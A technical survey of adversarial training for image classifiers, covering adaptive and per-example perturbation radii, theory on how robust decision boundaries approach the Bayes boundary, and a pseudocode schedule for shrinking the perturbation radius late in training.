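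Here A is half the distance between the class means in each coordinate, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The rare class needs the larger radius. In a one-dimensional example, w = 1, the class means are −1 and +1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and one class is four times as common as the other. If the common class has a radius of 0.1, the rare class needs a radius of about 0.66. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, no pair of radii below A satisfies the formula, so the method cannot fully offset the imbalance when the classes overlap that much.

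### Regions that end halfway to the next class

A ball around B that is small enough to exclude C is equally small in every other direction. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) corrects both the radius and the shape by replacing the ball with a Voronoi cell, which contains all inputs at least as close to its training example as to any other. If A, B and C have one example each, at 0, 1.00 and 1.04, B's cell runs from 0.5 to 1.02. Cells meet only at their boundaries, so the adversary cannot move examples of two classes to the same point inside both cells, and there is no ε to choose.

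In practice, the attack considers only the ten nearest examples from each of the other classes. It ignores examples of the same class because keeping the adversary away from them has no benefit. The attack follows the gradient as usual and stops when the next step would bring the perturbed input closer to an example of another class than to its starting point.

On MNIST, the Voronoi network was about as robust as that of Mądry and colleagues up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. At 0.4 it kept 76.3% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for theirs. That is a doubtful advantage, because Tramèr and colleagues found that hand-made changes of 0.4 altered the label people gave in 88% of the cases they tested. On CIFAR-10, both networks averaged 29% accuracy over a range of radii, but the Voronoi network was more accurate at large radii and less accurate on unperturbed images. These tests used two early gradient attacks,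 which are weaker than AutoAttack.

The distances between CIFAR-10 images explain why Voronoi cells reduce clean accuracy there. In the ℓ∞ norm, every training image is at least 54/255 from the nearest training image of another class, so its cell contains the whole ball of radius 27/255. This makes the cell larger than the usual ball around every image, including the ambiguous ones. Cells can also contain images of the wrong class. In the two-class tests of Hagai and Weiss, on average a quarter of the test images lay in the ℓ2 cell of a training image from the other class.

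The best shape also depends on the norm. In earlier work, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell considered two classes on concentric spheres and compared the boundary farthest from both classes in the ℓ2 norm with the one farthest in the ℓ∞ norm. If the spheres have radii 1 and 3, the ℓ2 boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from both. By their formula, in 3,072 dimensions the ℓ∞ boundary comes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.05 of the inner sphere. Cells that suit attacks in one norm can therefore leave the network vulnerable to attacks in another.

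Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use a similar region to change the definition of robustness itself. In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021), an example x must keep its label at every input x′ that satisfies

ρ(x, x′) < ρ(x′, other class or tie)

where ρ is a distance. The right-hand side is the distance from x′ to the nearest point where another class is more likely or two classes are equally likely. The required region is large where classes are far apart and shrinks to nothing where they meet. In the Gaussian example with a rare class at +1, the Bayes boundary is at 0.69. An example at 0.89 then has to keep its label only down to 0.79, halfway to the boundary.

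Under this definition, robustness never conflicts with clean accuracy. The target classifier is as accurate as the Bayes classifier and, among classifiers with that accuracy, locally the most robust. In the Gaussian example, its boundary stays at 0.69, whereas a fixed radius of 0.5 moves the best boundary to 1.39. The learning guarantee covers slightly smaller regions, obtained by multiplying the right-hand side by a factor κ below 1. A method is "neighborhood consistent" if, for every such κ, its predictions become robust on these regions as the amount of data grows. In the three-class example, κ = 0.5 shrinks B's region from (0.5, 1.02) to (0.67, 1.013).

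The definition depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows for photographs. Using the training examples in place of the true classes turns the required region into the Voronoi region that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use in practice, which has the same errors where data are sparse.

### Protecting salient regions

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) changes only the shape of the region. During training, the adversary may not change the pixels that matter most for recognizing the object, so that the network can learn fine details there. A map M marks these salient pixels with 1 and all others with 0, and the training attack δ becomes δ · (1 − M). The ball therefore has zero width in the salient directions and keeps a radius of 8/255 in the rest. During testing, the adversary may change every pixel.

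The map can come from people or from a trained network. The automatic version uses an adversarially trained network's gradient with respect to each input value. The map marks the smallest set of input values that together account for at least half of the gradient's total size.

The most relevant test uses photographs of 200 bird species, which differ in small details. The dataset has human-drawn outlines of the birds. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet.

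| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 34.63% | 22.19% | 4.59% |
| Human outlines protected | 52.28% | 33.74% | 5.04% |
| Automatic maps protected | 57.21% | 31.68% | 1.64% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 53.19% | 35.26% | 5.60% |

Fixed-radius training reduces clean accuracy by more than half, and protecting the birds reverses almost half of that drop without reducing robustness. But friendly adversarial training does slightly better on all three measures without using the bird's location. It trains on attacked images that the network only just misclassifies, instead of those with the highest loss. The improvement from protecting the birds may therefore come from weaker training attacks in general. The dataset also has only about 30 training images per species, so a shortage of data could explain part of the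 original drop in accuracy.

The results on CIFAR-10 depend on the network. For ResNet-18, protecting salient pixels raised clean accuracy from 74.39% to 82.34% and accuracy at 8/255 from 28.40% to 35.10%. PART does the reverse, reducing the changes allowed outside the important regions, and reached almost the same robust accuracy, 34.89%. The ResNet-18 baseline was weak, since Balaji and colleagues got 83.20% clean accuracy from fixed-radius training of the same architecture. With a wide network and a stronger baseline, protection raised clean accuracy from 83.85% to 86.07% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 45.52% to 36.50%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose and accuracy at 8/255 fell for both networks.

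### Radii at which the correct label changes

At a radius of 16/255, some perturbed CIFAR-10 images look like another class and others look unchanged. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) aim to make a network robust on the images that look unchanged without forcing the original label onto the others. They call human judgment of an image's class the "oracle", so they name their method oracle-aligned adversarial training. The method corrects the label and, for some of the attacks, the shape of the perturbation region.

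The training radius rises to 16 levels. The method uses conventional adversarial training until the radius reaches 12, and in the last quarter of training it alternates between two kinds of batch.

For the first kind, the algorithm attacks each image at a radius of at least 16 levels and then clips the result to the current training radius. The network learns to give the clipped image a mixture of its outputs for the original and the strongly perturbed version. Suppose it gives 90% frog and 5% deer for the original, and 30% frog and 60% deer for the perturbed version. If the original counts for 80% of the mixture, the target is 78% frog and 16% deer, which reflects that the image has become a little more like a deer.

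For the second kind, the attack has to keep the image looking the same. It maximizes the classification loss minus a penalty for perceptual distance, measured by comparing the internal features a network computes for the original and attacked images. The network then learns to give the attacked image the same output as the original.

Raising the fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard adversarial training of ResNet-18 lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%. Oracle-aligned training kept it at 80.24%. The table compares oracle-aligned training with adversarial weight perturbation, a strong baseline that also perturbs the network's weights during training. Addepalli and colleagues mainly used gradient-free attacks at 16/255, because gradient attacks on robust networks at that radius often change what people see in the image.

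| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, baseline | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% |
| ResNet-18, oracle-aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% |
| Wide network, baseline | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| Wide network, oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |

Removing the mixed labels and the perceptual penalty lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by about three points, to 77.16%. The rest of the difference from fixed-radius training at 16/255 must come from other parts of the procedure, such as the gradually rising radius.

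Some methods also adjust the label along with each example's radius. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes customized adversarial training, in which Cheng and colleagues choose a perturbation level for each example and smooth its label accordingly. Label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The common form spreads it evenly, so an ambiguous image of a cat would get as much extra probability for "truck" as for "dog", whereas the mixed labels of Addepalli and colleagues are more specific.

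### Whether a network should set its own radii

An attack on an image of a cat may succeed because an image of a dog is close by or because the network has learned cats badly. Instance adaptive training shrinks the radius in both cases, so the network may get small radii where it is merely weak, and those radii may then keep it weak. How serious this problem is depends on where a method gets the information it uses to set the radius.

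| Method | What it changes | Source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Instance adaptive training | Radius | Attacks on the network in training |
| Max-margin training | Radius | Distance to the network's own boundary |
| Vulnerability-aware budgets | Radius | The network's probabilities |
| DAFA | Radius and loss weight of each class | The network's average probabilities |
| Voronoi constraints | Radius and shape | Distances between training examples |
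| Protection of salient regions | Shape | People or a previously trained network |
| Oracle-aligned training | Label and shape | The network's outputs and perceptual distance |

The warm-up experiments of Balaji and colleagues support the objection. They explain that without a warm-up, the untrained network guesses at random, so attacks succeed and the radii shrink rapidly. For the wide network on CIFAR-100, leaving out the warm-up raised clean accuracy from 68.80% to 75.48% but lowered robust accuracy from 24.36% to 13.71%. Both runs used the same images, with the same distances between classes, so a method that measured only how close the classes are would have reached similar radii, and probably similar robustness, with or without the warm-up.

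Balls around CIFAR-10 training images of different classes do not overlap at radii below 27/255, so overlap within the training set cannot explain a radius of 3/255 or 4/255. The cause may be an ambiguous picture or a weak network. Balaji and colleagues selected the ambiguous pictures they show to illustrate the method, so these examples don't establish how many small radii belong to clear pictures that are hard for the network to classify.

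Max-margin training can also overestimate a margin if its attack misses a nearby adversarial example, and it then trains at the wrong point. In the comparison by Fakorede and colleagues, a wide network with max-margin training was slightly more robust than one with standard adversarial training under 20 PGD steps (57.12% compared with 56.12%), but much less robust under AutoAttack (44.52% compared with 51.92%). Ding and colleagues had tested for misleading gradients with a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, which found nothing that PGD had missed. Balaji and colleagues tested with up to 2,000 PGD steps, but adding steps to one attack does not replace testing with different attacks.

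Max-margin training also provides evidence against the objection. Although it allows small radii, it left fewer training images with tiny margins than a fixed radius did. It trains on points at the decision boundary, so the loss keeps pushing the boundary away from the image. Instance adaptive training has much the same effect because it keeps testing a slightly larger radius. An image with a small radius can therefore get a larger one later. However, if the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, both methods suspend adversarial training on that image until the network classifies it correctly.

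Lee and colleagues show that hard classes can benefit from a larger radius, although neighboring classes then do somewhat worse. It is therefore risky to treat low robustness as proof that a smaller radius is needed.

A direct test would be to compare the radii that different networks assign to the same images. If a small network assigns a cat image a radius of 3 levels and a larger one assigns it 12, the small radius mostly reflected the small network's weakness. If several networks agree on 3, and people start to see a dog just beyond that distance, the classes are probably close there. Image contrast could be another check, independent of the network, since Addepalli and colleagues observed that low-contrast images change class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones.

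A lower limit on the radius reduces the risk, but where two classes really are closer than twice the limit, their balls overlap and the original conflict returns. Balaji and colleagues used a limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, and the second formula of Fakorede and colleagues never goes below 8/255.

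## What happens to the decision boundary as the radius goes to zero

Radius annealing uses the same radius for every example but lowers it toward zero late in training. Whether this can restore lost distinctions between nearby classes depends partly on how the best possible classifier changes as the radius falls. For two classes, mathematicians have worked this out in some detail by treating a classifier as a region of input space and tracking how its boundary moves.

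### Adversarial risk as a price on the boundary

Let A be the region where the classifier predicts class 1, and Aᶜ the rest of the input space, where it predicts class 0. Let ρ₀(A) be the probability that a random example belongs to class 0 and lies in A, and define ρ₁ likewise for class 1. The ordinary risk, or clean error rate, is ρ₀(A) + ρ₁(Aᶜ).

An adversary with radius ε can fool the classifier on a class 0 example if the example lies within ε of A, and on a class 1 example if it lies within ε of Aᶜ. With a superscript ε for "all points within ε of", the adversarial risk is

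R_ε(A) = ρ₀(A^ε) + ρ₁((Aᶜ)^ε)

The set A^ε consists of A itself and a band of width ε around it. Separating the bands from the regions gives

R_ε(A) = ρ₀(A) + ρ₁(Aᶜ) + [ρ₀(band just outside A) + ρ₁(band just inside A)]

The first two terms are the ordinary risk. The bracket counts correctly classified examples that lie close enough to the boundary for the adversary to push them across. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove this identity for any way of measuring distance. They write the bracket as ε times a "nonlocal perimeter" of A. When ε is small and the densities of the two classes are continuous, this perimeter is approximately the length of the boundary, with each piece weighted by the total density of examples there.

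The radius therefore sets the penalty per unit of boundary. A boundary through empty space adds no penalty, and one that winds through crowded regions adds a large one. The best classifier's boundary includes a detail only if that detail lowers the ordinary risk by more than the penalty it adds, so lowering the radius allows finer details.

### A strip that disappears

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, with density 1. Class 1 fills a strip of width w = 0.1, from 0.45 to 0.55, and class 0 fills the rest. The classes touch, so they conflict at every positive radius, unlike B and C in the three-class example.

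A classifier that predicts class 0 everywhere misclassifies the whole strip, so its risk is w. A classifier that predicts class 1 exactly on the strip makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but the adversary can push class 0 inputs within ε of an edge into the strip and class 1 inputs within ε of an edge out of it. Each edge adds 2ε to the risk, for a total of 4ε, provided the strip is at least 2ε wide.

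No other classifier does better than both. Call a point of the strip safe if the classifier predicts class 1 everywhere within ε of it. If no point is safe, the adversary succeeds on the whole strip and the risk is at least w. Otherwise, let *a* be the leftmost safe point. All strip points to the left of *a* are errors under attack. The classifier predicts class 1 all the way from *a* to *a* − ε, so the adversary also succeeds on every class 0 point between *a* − 2ε and the strip. These two stretches have a combined length of at least 2ε. The same argument on the right adds another 2ε, so

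lowest risk = min(w, 4ε)

At ε = 0.02, a classifier that keeps the strip has an adversarial risk of 0.08, while one that erases it has a risk of 0.10, so the best classifier keeps it. At ε = 0.03, keeping the strip would give a risk of 0.12, so the best classifier erases it and its clean error rises from 0 to 10%. The switch happens at ε = 0.025, a quarter of the strip's width. Lowering the radius from 0.03 to 0.02 therefore brings the strip back, but against an adversary who still has a radius of 0.03, the classifier with the strip has a risk of 0.12 instead of 0.10.

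Even when the strip survives, its edges can move slightly without changing the adversarial risk. Moving an edge outward by up to ε adds as many adversarial errors on class 0 as it removes on class 1. At ε = 0.02, predicting class 1 from 0.43 to 0.57 also gives an adversarial risk of 0.08, but a clean error of 4%. The range of edge positions with the same adversarial risk shrinks in proportion to the radius.

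Details with blurred edges disappear at smaller radii than equally wide details with sharp edges. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* proves a general "erase-or-retain" rule for a detail of width h in which the probability of the favored class exceeds one half by about h^β. Up to constants, erasing the detail adds h^(β+1) to the error, since the classifier loses an advantage of h^β over a width h, and keeping it adds ε. The strip is the limiting case β = 0, where the detail disappears once ε is comparable to its width. With β = 1, the probability changes steadily across the boundary, and a detail has to be wider than about √ε to survive. At a radius of 0.0001, that width is about 0.01, a hundred times the radius.

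### How close the best robust classifier comes to the Bayes classifier

In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, one of them making up 20% of the data, the Bayes boundary was at 0.69 and the best robust boundary at a radius of 0.5 was at 1.39. In *Adversarial Classification*, García Trillos and Murray (2020) derived a condition for the best robust boundary that gives the positions in between. On a line, the density of class 1 a distance ε inside its region has to equal the density of class 0 a distance ε outside it. For the two Gaussians, this puts the boundary at 0.69/(1 − ε), which is 0.77 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.70 at a radius of 0.01, so the error in the boundary's position shrinks roughly in proportion to the radius. García Trillos and Murray also prove that, in one dimension and under mild assumptions, following the boundary from the Bayes classifier in this way gives the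 best robust classifier for all small enough radii.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, extend this kind of guarantee to any number of dimensions and any norm. They measure the gap between the best robust region A_ε and the Bayes region A₀ by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, and for any ε up to 1, they prove that

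- the distance is at most C₀√ε if the Bayes boundary is locally Lipschitz, which allows corners but not infinitely sharp cusps;
- the distance is at most C₁ε if the Bayes boundary is also smooth relative to the norm.

For the ℓ2 norm, a boundary is smooth if its direction changes at a bounded rate. For the ℓ∞ norm, some shapes with corners, including the cube, also count as smooth. The theorem assumes that the distribution is known and that the classifier may be any region. Both densities must be continuous and change at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary, and their sum must be positive everywhere. The difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

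The theorem does not cover the strip, because the density of class 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at its edges. Direct calculation shows that the best edges still lie within ε of the true ones once the strip survives. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, allow such jumps and prove that the best robust classifiers approach a Bayes classifier as ε goes to zero, under an extra condition on its boundary. They do not give a convergence rate.

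The proof by Morris and colleagues shows why corners are harder. Suppose the robust region extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region, into an area where class 0 is more common. Cutting a ball of radius r out of the protruding part protects class 0 examples and exposes class 1 examples. The exposed examples can lie in a ball of radius r + 2ε, whose volume in d dimensions is larger by a factor of about 1 + 2dε/r. The cut lowers the risk if class 0's advantage, which is at least proportional to D, exceeds this relative increase in volume. No such cut can improve the best classifier, so D is at most of the order of dε/r. Along a smooth boundary, r can be fixed, so D is of the order of dε. At a corner, r can only be about as large as D, so D² is of the order of dε and D is of the order of √(dε).

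Morris and colleagues also analyse a right-angled corner, assuming a penalty of ε per unit of boundary length and a density for each class that grows with distance from the boundary. Rounding the corner with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by 0.43r and adds clean errors of about 0.019r³. The two effects balance when r is about 2.7√ε, which moves the tip of the corner back by about 1.1√ε. When ε is 0.01, the tip recedes by 0.11. Under the same assumptions, the edge of a disc of radius 1 recedes by only about 0.01. Because the calculation compares only rounded corners, it suggests but does not prove that √ε is the best possible rate.

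### Dimensions and sample sizes

*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) gave an earlier bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)). This is nearly useless in 3,072 dimensions, where even a radius of one millionth gives 0.996. The new bounds remove the dimension from the exponent, but it still affects the constants. For a smooth boundary, C₁ is d times a number that depends on the densities, the norm and the part of the input space considered. If that number were 1, guaranteeing that the boundary of a 3,072-dimensional problem stays within 0.1 of the Bayes boundary would require a radius below 0.00003, less than a hundredth of one color level. The value 1 is only an illustration, but it shows that the theorem may not give a useful bound for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

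A second theorem replaces the known distribution with n random examples. In more than two dimensions, it requires (log n / n)^(1/d) to be smaller than a constant times ε^(3/2) for the √ε bound, and smaller than a constant times a power of ε slightly above 2 for the ε bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, n must be at least ε^(−3d/2) for the first bound and ε^(−2d) for the second. If the images filled a ten-dimensional space, a radius of 8/255 would require more than 10²² examples for the first bound and about 10³⁰ for the second, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Morris and colleagues expect that about ε^(−d) examples, or 10¹⁵ in this case, might be enough for the ε bound, and attribute the excess to their method of proof.

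The finite-sample theorem also assumes that both classes have positive density everywhere in the region considered. Bungert and Stinson call this condition unreasonable for classification because it would mean that the classes are entirely mixed, which is not true of, for example, photographs of ships and cats.

With a fixed dataset, a radius that keeps shrinking eventually violates the sample requirement. On CIFAR-10, the balls around training images of different classes do not overlap at 8/255, so some classifier has zero adversarial risk on the training set at that radius. The same classifier has zero risk at every smaller radius, so it remains optimal on the training set as the radius shrinks. If annealing restores distinctions on CIFAR-10, the effect must come from what the network can represent, how it learns and how it treats new images.

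*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* gives another reason to expect diminishing returns. It splits the worst-case error into one part due to limited data and one due to the adversary, and the first part dominates below a certain radius. For densities and boundaries of moderate smoothness (the case β = 1, with enough examples near the boundary), that radius is on the order of n^(−2/(d+2)) in the ℓ2 norm. With 50,000 examples, this is about 0.0007 in one dimension and 0.16 in ten, again ignoring constants. Reducing the radius much further would mostly leave the error due to limited data.

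### The boundary as a curvature flow

A penalty on boundary length affects curved boundaries differently from straight ones. Suppose class 1 fills a disc of radius R in a plane with density 1 everywhere. If the classifier predicts class 1 on a disc of radius R′, with R′ within ε of R, its adversarial risk under an ℓ2 attack is 4πεR′. This is lowest at R′ = R − ε, so the boundary moves inward by ε, whereas the strip's straight edges could stay where they were. The predicted disc disappears once R is less than 2ε.

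Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, connect this effect to mean curvature flow, a well-studied process in which every point of a curve or surface moves perpendicular to it at a speed equal to its curvature. Bumps flatten, dents fill in and small islands shrink until they vanish. Their result applies to a modified form of adversarial training:

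1. The procedure starts with the Bayes classifier A₀.
2. It gives every input the label that the current classifier A_k predicts, which may differ from the true one.
3. It weights every input by its distance from the boundary of A_k, divided by ε.
4. It chooses the next classifier A_(k+1) to minimize the total weight of the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, plus the nonlocal perimeter of A_(k+1), which still depends on the true labels.
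5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to T/ε times, where T is the adversary's total budget over all rounds.

The weights penalize relabeling an input more the farther it is from the old boundary. Without them, a smooth boundary would never move when ε is small. Bungert and colleagues prove that as ε goes to zero, the sequence of classifiers converges to a mean curvature flow with an added drift toward regions with fewer examples. They assume a bounded convex input space, continuously differentiable densities whose sum stays above some positive constant, and a smooth Bayes boundary inside that space. The convergence holds until the flow's first singularity, for example when a region vanishes or splits in two.

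If the density is uniform, a disc of initial radius R₀ has radius √(R₀² − 2T) after a total budget of T. A disc of radius 0.2 vanishes at T = 0.02 and one of radius 0.1 at T = 0.005, so a detail half the size disappears after a quarter of the budget.

The flow starts from the Bayes classifier and simplifies its boundary as the budget grows, whereas annealing starts from a robust classifier and reduces the radius. Running the flow backward would not recover the lost detail, because once the smaller disc has vanished, the boundary contains no trace of it. A network can recover that information only by fitting the training labels. After its first step, the modified scheme uses the true labels only in the perimeter, which penalizes boundaries but does not reward correct predictions. The result therefore describes how robustness removes detail but gives no procedure for restoring it.

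### From the best classifier to a trained network

Although the best classifier recovers fine detail as the radius shrinks, gradient descent may not find it. Late in training, a network's weights are adapted to the larger radius, so annealing works only if small updates can take them to a good classifier for the smaller radius in the time that remains. None of these theorems shows whether they can. Even at a fixed radius, trained networks can fall well short of the best classifier, as Bhagoji and colleagues found for cats and horses.

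The strip shows one way small updates could fail. Suppose training at ε = 0.03 produces a classifier that doesn't predict class 1 anywhere in the strip, and the radius then drops to 0.02. If the classifier starts to predict class 1 on a short interval in the middle of the strip, its adversarial risk stays at 0.10 until the interval is wider than 2ε = 0.04, because until then every point in the interval is within ε of an edge. An algorithm that moved a hard boundary in small steps would therefore not lower the risk with its first steps.

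Networks can avoid this trap because they output probabilities. Slightly raising the probability of class 1 across the middle 0.06 of the strip lowers the worst-case error at the central points a little and does not affect class 0, so the average worst-case error falls immediately. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray prove that allowing outputs between 0 and 1 makes the problem convex without changing its lowest risk. A convex problem has no local minima worse than the best solution. The problem is convex in the outputs at each input, but gradient descent changes the weights, where this guarantee no longer holds.

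The theorem closest to real networks is in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026). It covers two-class networks with one hidden layer and ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The training objective is the ordinary loss, plus ε times a penalty on how much the output can change within the ball, plus λ times weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the number of examples n and the number of hidden units grow, and ε and λ shrink at suitable rates, a subsequence of the best networks converges to a Bayes classifier. One permitted choice is n hidden units and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which is about 0.027 for 50,000 examples.

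Where the two classes are equally likely, moving the boundary does not affect clean accuracy, so several Bayes classifiers may exist. As the radius goes to zero, adversarial training favors a classifier that needs only small weights and whose output changes little with the input. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional dataset in which part of the boundary is arbitrary. Ordinary training produced a boundary that oscillated to fit individual training points, while adversarial training produced a much shorter one. Shrinking the radius toward zero can therefore produce a different classifier from setting it to exactly zero, even though both classifiers have the best possible clean accuracy.

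But this result also requires a near-optimal solution, one where the gap between the training objective and its minimum shrinks faster than ε. The robustness penalty is itself proportional to ε, so a larger optimization error could hide its effect. The weight decay also has to shrink in proportion to the radius, so the theorem does not apply to a schedule that changes only the radius. Lunk and colleagues also note that their objective matches the standard min-max objective only for particular losses, which do not include cross-entropy, and that they have no proof for deep networks or more than two classes.

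Their experiments go beyond the theory. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at several radii with the weight decay fixed, and examined existing 50-layer networks for ImageNet. At small radii, clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary training, but the gradients with respect to the pixels were clearly smaller and more concentrated on a few pixels. This agrees with the predicted difference between a small radius and none. But each network was trained at only one radius, so the comparison does not show whether one network can lose a distinction at a large radius and regain it at a small one.

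In the theorems, annealing has no advantage in clean accuracy over ordinary training, because the best classifier at radius zero is a Bayes classifier whatever the earlier radii were. Annealing could have an advantage only if the weights carried over from the robust phase preserve some robustness while the network relearns the fine distinctions.

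## How to shrink the radius late in training

Radius annealing can keep the rest of the min-max procedure unchanged, so it takes only a few lines of code to add. When the radius starts to shrink, training continues from the weights learned so far.

### Origin and rationale

It is unclear who first proposed shrinking the radius late in training. Searches of research papers and forums found no original statement of the idea, so it has no standard wording. LessWrong's *Adversarial Training* page, which collects the online forum's posts on the subject, lists 15 titles, none about shrinking the radius. In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one reader asks how large a radius is reasonable, but nobody suggests lowering it during training.

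Some papers on adversarial training use the word "annealing" for something other than shrinking the radius. *Amata* (2020) increases the number of attack steps as training goes on, to save computation in the early epochs. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) keeps the radius at 8/255 and lowers a temperature that controls how evenly the training labels spread probability over the classes.

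The closest precedent comes from a different kind of training. Geras and Sutton (2014), in *Scheduled denoising autoencoders*, trained networks to reconstruct images from damaged copies. A noise level of 0.7 sets each value in the image to zero with a probability of 70%. Under heavy noise, a network has to use information from distant parts of the image, so it learns coarse features. Under light noise it can fill the gaps from neighboring pixels and learns fine, local features. Geras and Sutton lowered the noise in steps so that one network would learn both. They then measured how well a linear classifier could label CIFAR-10 images from the learned features. These are the results for networks with 2,000 features:

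| Noise during training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3, the best single level | 41.95% |
| Falling from 0.7 to 0.15 | 40.1% |
| Rising from 0.3 to 0.7 | 46.7% |
| Random level between 0.1 and 0.7 for each batch | 44.85% |

The order of the noise levels mattered, and some coarse features remained after the noise decreased. In a network whose noise fell from 0.7 to 0.1, 632 of the 2,000 features most resembled features learned at fixed levels of 0.4 or more, compared with 94 in a network trained only at 0.1.

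In radius annealing, the perturbation radius takes the place of the noise. At a large radius the adversary can reverse fine features, so the network has to rely on broad ones. As the radius falls, fine features become useful again and the network can add them to the broad ones it has already learned. In the earlier example with two Gaussian features, Goh's formula puts this change at a radius of about 0.1, below which the narrow feature agrees better with the label under attack than the broad one does.

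Geras and Sutton expected scheduling to help other methods of learning features, but their results support shrinking the radius only loosely. They used random noise instead of worst-case perturbations and measured ordinary test error, so their results don't show whether the surviving coarse features made the network more robust. The benefit also shrank when they then trained the whole network with labels, from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points with 5,000 features and from 2.3 to 0.1 with 1,000. Adversarial training uses labels throughout, so the smaller gains are probably the better guide.

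Most published schedules for adversarial training strengthen the attack over time instead of weakening it. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) begins with unperturbed images and strengthens the attack whenever the network copes with the current one, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) raises the radius on MNIST by 0.01 per epoch. This order, too, is defended as a way to learn simple things first. According to *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024), weak attacks at the start let a network learn simple robust features before complicated ones. A rising radius is meant to make the final network as robust as possible at the target radius, whereas a falling one is meant to recover clean accuracy on close classes.

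In one experiment in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020), a fully trained 50-layer network classified adversarial images from the first epochs of its own training almost as well as unperturbed ones, so the strong attacks used early in training had probably contributed little to its robustness. This is more of a problem for a schedule that uses the full radius only at the beginning than for one that keeps it until late in training.

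### The schedule

Let ε₀ be the starting radius and ε₁ the final one. The radius stays at ε₀ until time T₁, falls until T₂, and stays at ε₁ until training ends at T. With s for the completed fraction of the decay, the two usual forms are

linear: ε(t) = ε₀ + s · (ε₁ − ε₀)

cosine: ε(t) = ε₁ + (ε₀ − ε₁) · (1 + cos πs) / 2

In pseudocode, for an ℓ∞ adversary with K attack steps:

```
for t = 0 to T − 1:
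    if t < T1:
        eps = eps_start
    else:
        s = min(1, (t − T1) / (T2 − T1))
        eps = eps_start + s * (eps_end − eps_start)      # linear
        # cosine: eps = eps_end + (eps_start − eps_end) * (1 + cos(pi * s)) / 2

    draw a batch of images x with labels y
    delta = 0
    if eps > 0:
        delta = random point with every value in [−eps, eps]
        repeat K times:
            g = gradient of loss(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to delta
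            delta = delta + (eps / 4) * sign(g)
            clip every value of delta to [−eps, eps]
            clip x + delta to the valid pixel range and recompute delta

    update theta with learning rate lr(t) to lower loss(theta, x + delta, y)
```

If the radius falls from 8/255 to zero, the linear and cosine schedules both reach 4/255 halfway through the decay. A quarter of the way through, the radius is 6/255 on the linear schedule and 6.8/255 on the cosine schedule. Three quarters of the way through, it is 2/255 on the linear schedule and 1.2/255 on the cosine schedule. The cosine schedule therefore spends more time near both ends of the range, which gives the network longer to learn at small radii without lengthening the decay.

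### Choosing the settings

**Starting radius.** The natural choice is the radius at which the finished network should be robust. A reply to the reader's question below *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggested training just below the radius where error starts to climb steeply, which is roughly where perturbed images begin to fool people, but gave a 30% chance of a misunderstanding. On CIFAR-10, error has no flat stretch before it climbs. *SORA* (2026), which tests a fast form of adversarial training, reports clean accuracy of 87.9% after training at 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255, 72.2% at 12/255 and 67.7% at 16/255.

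Annealing will probably reduce robustness somewhat, and starting with a radius larger than the target does little directly to offset this. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tried training radii 10% and 20% above the test radius of 8/255 and found that they could "marginally improve robustness". Large radii also make training harder. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to more scattered gradients, which make the result more sensitive to the learning rate, and recommends a radius warm-up. Warm-up can be combined with annealing by raising the radius, holding it level and then lowering it.

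When to start shrinking the radius depends on the learning rate, because the network can relearn a distinction only while its weights can still change. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* uses a common recipe of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Multiplying each rate by its number of epochs gives 10, 0.5 and 0.05, a rough measure of how much the weights can change in each phase. By this measure, about 5% of the total remains if the radius starts shrinking at epoch 100, and less than 0.5% if it starts at epoch 150.

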